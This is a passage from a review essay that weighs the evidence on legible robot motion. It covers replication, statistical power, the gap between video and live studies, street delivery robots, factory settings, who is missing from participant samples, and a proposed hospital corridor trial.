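The second hallway study comes closest to a replication. With 45 new participants, it again found steadier walking with Social Momentum than with no legibility, on a measure the researchers had named in their hypotheses. But the second group was distracted, and the same team ran both studies with the same robot. The study therefore supports the effect on walking in that setting, but it can't show whether another team would find it.

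Most other support comes from new experiments that found effects in the same direction. Dragan and colleagues, Busch and colleagues, and Dinh and colleagues all found that people inferred a robot's goal sooner from legible motion. They used different robots and tasks, so the effect is probably not peculiar to one robot. But they also defined legible motion differently and compared it with different alternatives, so the experiments can't establish a common effect size.

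Counting significant results is a poor way to judge whether the studies agree. Suppose two teams each compare two groups of 20 people, and the true effect is medium. Both teams will get a significant result only about 11 percent of the time. In 45 percent of cases, one will get a significant result and the other a null, so they will seem to disagree. Chang and colleagues' marginal result may therefore be compatible with the tea-order result.

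The stopped-video experiment would be the easiest to repeat because anyone with the original videos could do it without a robot. If the true effect is as small as the published one, comparing two videos with 80 percent power would require about 190 people per video.

The tea-order task would need fewer people, because each would try both motions. Detecting a gain of half the standard deviation of individual gains with 80 percent power would take 34 people, and detecting a gain of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 90. The robot is a bigger obstacle to replication, because many research robots are expensive or unique, and a path that is legible on one arm may look different on another. A team with a different robot would have to check with a separate group of viewers that its legible path was easier to read. Otherwise, a null result in the shared task could simply mean that the path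 was unclear.

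## Do the laboratory results hold in workplaces and public places?

Nobody seems to have run a long, controlled trial of legible motion in a workplace or public place. The available evidence comes from comparisons of video, virtual and live encounters, and from short field studies that mostly had no comparison condition. It suggests that people form fairly similar opinions of a robot on screen and in person, but may find its signals much harder to understand in person.

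### How laboratory tasks favor legible motion

Legible motion can save time only if the person doesn't know the robot's goal, the direct path would be ambiguous, and the person looks early enough to benefit. Researchers usually design their tasks so that all of this is true. Over a working day, the saving is smaller:

```
time saved = reaches × share with unknown goal × share of those that are ambiguous
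             × share of those seen in time × seconds saved per reach
```

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 reaches in a shift. The worker doesn't know the goal of 200, the direct path is ambiguous for 100 of those, and the worker looks in time for 50. If each saves half a second, the total is 25 seconds. A legible path that delayed the arm by 0.05 seconds on every reach would cost 50 seconds, so the robot should use it only where it might help. (These numbers are invented.)

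Several features of laboratory studies could bias the measured benefit:

| Feature | Likely bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible goals | Too large | People's first guesses were worse with 20 objects than with five |
| Ambiguous layouts | Too large | Legible motion helped in the ambiguous tea order but not in the clear one |
| Instructions to watch and guess | Too large | Only 38 percent of people noticed HERB's suggestions when it released the block without a delay |
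| Slow robots | Either way | People waited for a slow arm to stop before taking an object |
| No noise or bystanders | Probably too large | People understood a robot's signals less well in a museum than online |
| Young university participants | Unclear | Few studies compare them with anyone else |

A slow robot gives people time to use an early cue, but also time to avoid the robot without one. Goyal and colleagues kept their hallway robot to 0.33 m/s, the manufacturer's recommended limit. The animated delivery robot in *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) moved at 1.2 m/s. A person walking toward the robot at 1.11 m/s would close a 5 m gap in 3.5 seconds with the hallway robot and 2.2 seconds with the delivery robot.

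Laboratory tasks can also understate the benefit if, like the tea-order task, they give people nothing else to do in the time they save.

### The same robot on a screen and in the room

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested the same signals online and live. A mobile robot conveyed five messages, including that it was about to turn, needed attention or had an error. It used either a strip of colored lights or a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which gestured, turned its head and spoke. The researchers analyzed answers from 97 people who watched videos and 139 who watched the real robot at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Both groups chose each message's meaning from six options.

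Online viewers answered correctly 65 percent of the time and museum visitors 35 percent. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, larger than the 1.2 estimated for legible motion in the hallway study. Accuracy fell most for the lights, so an online study alone would have understated the humanoid's advantage over them. Across both settings, 77 percent of answers correctly identified a turn when the humanoid announced it, compared with 33 percent for the lights.

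The museum was still a much easier setting than a street. The researchers screened off the area, played a sound at the start and end of each message, and asked visitors to watch. People on their way somewhere might do worse.

But the physical setting may not explain the whole drop. Online viewers could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, and some may have had a poor view. Also, 67 percent of the online group came from Germany, compared with 41 percent of the museum group.

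The study tested displays and gestures, and there seems to be no similar comparison between video and real life for legible paths. A legible path might lose less of its effect in real life than a coded light would, but only if passersby see it from a good angle.

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) separately examined the effects of using a real or simulated robot and of taking part or only watching. The study divided 160 people into four groups of 40. One group followed a real wheeled robot around a laboratory and then worked with it to inspect paintings. Another did the same in a simulation, using a keyboard. The other two groups watched recordings of these sessions.

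Ratings of the real and simulated robots differed little. In the robot-following task, people rated the real robot's competence at 4.85 out of 7 and the simulated robot's at 4.55. Discomfort ratings did not differ significantly. Taking part, rather than watching, had no consistent effect on perceived competence. People who watched the real robot on video rated it higher than those who followed it (5.05 against 4.65), but in the painting task, people who took part gave higher ratings than those who watched. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to all video ratings.

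Effort ratings differed more. People who worked with the real robot rated their effort at 1.98 out of 7, while those who watched it on video gave 3.05 and those who used the simulation gave 3.53. Participants apparently found watching and answering questions harder than walking around the room. But Tsoi and colleagues recruited the live participants through flyers and word of mouth, and the others online, so the differences could partly reflect who took part.

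*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 34 studies. It compared robots in the room with robots shown on a screen or in virtual reality, and found no significant difference in how human-like or socially present the robots seemed or in how engaged people were. It concludes that virtual robots are a viable alternative to physical ones.

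This conclusion is too broad for legibility research. The 95 percent interval for the engagement correlation was about −0.4 to 0.04, so a moderate difference is still possible. The results also varied between studies by much more than chance explains. None of the three outcomes measured whether people could infer a robot's goal.

People may behave differently in virtual and real settings even when their opinions of the robot are similar. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one. It also reports that Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, in *Virtual reality check*, found no significant differences in trust or engagement between a real, a virtual and an on-screen service robot. The distances people kept from the robot differed between settings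 but became more similar over time. A short virtual study could therefore give misleading results about passing distance even if its questionnaire results apply to real robots.

Video may work better when only the robot moves. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites earlier work that found strong agreement between people's responses to a live robot approaching them and to one on video. In a hallway, the person and robot react to each other, which a recording can't reproduce.

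### Robots on public streets

In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, spending a week in each. They chose the sites partly because the robots had been operating there for more than a year, so the novelty should have worn off.

People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside. To clear their path, the robots played a car horn sound or a polite spoken request. In the busier district, which had about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, few people looked down at the 72-cm-tall robots, and near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. In the quieter district, people often stopped to watch, and some touched the robots or opened the lids of their food compartments.

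People could tell from the spoken request that the robot was trying to pass, but not on which side. They could respond by clearing the whole path, so a smooth encounter doesn't show that they had inferred the robot's route. Cheon and Shin describe patterns of behavior and had no comparison condition, such as a silent robot, so their study can't show how much the request helped.

One limitation of the laboratory studies is that participants expected to meet a robot. Even the distracted people in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study knew that a robot would come towards them on every crossing. In a dense crowd, someone may not notice a robot until it is right beside them, and a swerve can't communicate anything to a person who hasn't seen it.

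*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) is a field study of an urban robot that needed help when it was uncertain. In 15.5 hours of observation, researchers recorded 29 cases in which passersby helped, or about one every half hour. They also interviewed people who had engaged with the robot. Those people can explain why they helped, but not whether others walked on because they hadn't noticed the robot, hadn't understood it or didn't want to help.

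None of this field research compares legible with direct motion. There also seems to be no such trial in a hospital, shop or warehouse, although one may exist in research on logistics or service robots that legibility papers don't cite. Goyal and colleagues are now transferring their hallway system to an academic building to study more natural encounters with crowds. That would be useful, although many of the passersby will probably be students and university staff again.

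### When factory workers already know the plan

Factory workers often know what a robot will do next because it follows a fixed schedule. A legible path then adds nothing.

In mixed production, workers again need to infer the robot's goal. If each product needs different parts, the robot could reach for any of several bins next, as in the tea-order task. Legible motion should help most when the order changes constantly and the worker can start a different job depending on which part the robot is reaching for.

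Occasional changes are harder to communicate through motion. Suppose a worker is 95 percent sure that the robot will take the left-hand cup, but it reaches for the right-hand one. On the same illustrative scale as before, at a height of 20 cm the worker would give the right-hand cup a 16 percent probability with the direct path and 38 percent with the bent one. Even with the bent path, the worker should still expect the left-hand cup. A light or spoken notice would probably work better, and the robot could reserve it for schedule changes.

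Few results from real production lines are available to test whether the laboratory results hold there. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* describes how Weistroffer and colleagues compared real and virtual assembly-line work. In the real setting, people completed more tasks and felt a greater need to adapt their behavior. A virtual factory may therefore give a poor estimate of how much time legible motion saves.

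Researchers also control the pace of work in ways a factory might not. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024), people assembled parts with a robot in matching laboratory and simulated setups, while a "traffic light" regulated their speed. Regulating speed makes the two setups easier to compare, but a worker's own pace determines whether they or the robot waits, so controlling it could make legible behavior seem more or less useful than it would be in a factory.

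### Who is missing from the studies?

The participants in Goyal and colleagues' first hallway study were 22 years old on average and rated their familiarity with robotics at 3.7 out of 5. Other samples are older but still fairly young. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies, and the average age was about 32 where researchers reported it. Online studies can reach older people. The viewers in Cohen and colleagues' study of a four-legged robot averaged 42, but they didn't have to see a signal from an awkward angle or step out of the robot's way.

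Tsoi and colleagues included 15 people aged 65 or over among their 160 participants, but everyone needed normal or corrected vision, and the live participants had to be able to walk comfortably and stand for 20 to 30 minutes. These requirements are reasonable for the task, but they exclude people who could have the most trouble with a robot in a corridor.

Someone who uses a wheelchair or a walker may need longer to change course, so an early signal could help them more than it helps a student. But the signal might still come too late. In the hallway study, conflicts under the best controller ended an average of 1.63 seconds before the closest approach, which isn't enough for someone who needs two seconds to turn. People with low vision may miss a swerve or a projected arrow. A spoken message could reach them, but it would need to include where the robot was going.

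The studies also include few experienced operators. Students who know about robotics may understand how a planner works, but someone who has worked beside a robot arm for months might notice a departure from its routine sooner.

Passing customs could also change the results. Most encounters in the hallway study ended on the same side, so a robot that signals that side is doing what people already expect. In the earlier hallway example, a person with no expectation would see a 20-cm drift to the right and infer a 92 percent probability that the robot will take the right side. For someone who expects a robot to take the left side four times out of five, that probability is only 75 percent. A robot tuned in one country may therefore have to signal earlier or more strongly in another, or just change its default side.

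### A field trial that could answer the question

A hospital corridor would be a good place for a trial, because a delivery robot could meet both staff who see it daily and patients and visitors who have never seen it. The robot would take a direct path on some days and a legible path on others, in random order. On half of the days with each path, it would also project an arrow onto the floor. The trial would show whether the legible path and the arrow each help, and whether the legible path still adds anything when people can see the arrow.

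The robot should travel at the same speed and leave people the same amount of room on both paths, but move to its side earlier on the legible one. Otherwise, people might walk more smoothly because the robot gave them more space, as may have happened in the hallway study.

The main measure could be how often people stop, step back or change sides when the robot is within 2 m. Cameras would have to cover everyone in the corridor, including people who never look at the robot. The researchers should also record how long the robot takes and count near-collisions. They should interview a random sample of passersby, because interviewing only people who stopped to look would miss those who hadn't noticed the signal.

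Suppose people make these late changes in 20 percent of encounters with the direct path and 15 percent with the legible one. If all encounters were independent, the trial would need about 900 with each path for 80 percent power. But encounters on the same day are likely to be similar, because some days are busier than others. With 100 encounters a day and a correlation of 0.02 between those on the same day, each path would need about 2,700 encounters, or 27 days. The whole trial would take about 11 working weeks. (The rates and correlation are invented, and a pilot would have to estimate them.)

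The same days could test the arrow's average effect, if it is about as large. Testing whether the arrow changes the benefit of the legible path would take roughly four times as long. To study long-term learning, several wards would each have to keep one version of the robot for months, because staff who keep switching between versions don't get long practice with only one.

The researchers should also test some of the staff with the same robot in a quiet corridor. If the legible path helped there but not on the wards, crowding or divided attention would be a likely reason. If it helped in neither place, the path may have been unclear to begin with, and the trial would provide little evidence about whether good laboratory results hold in workplaces.
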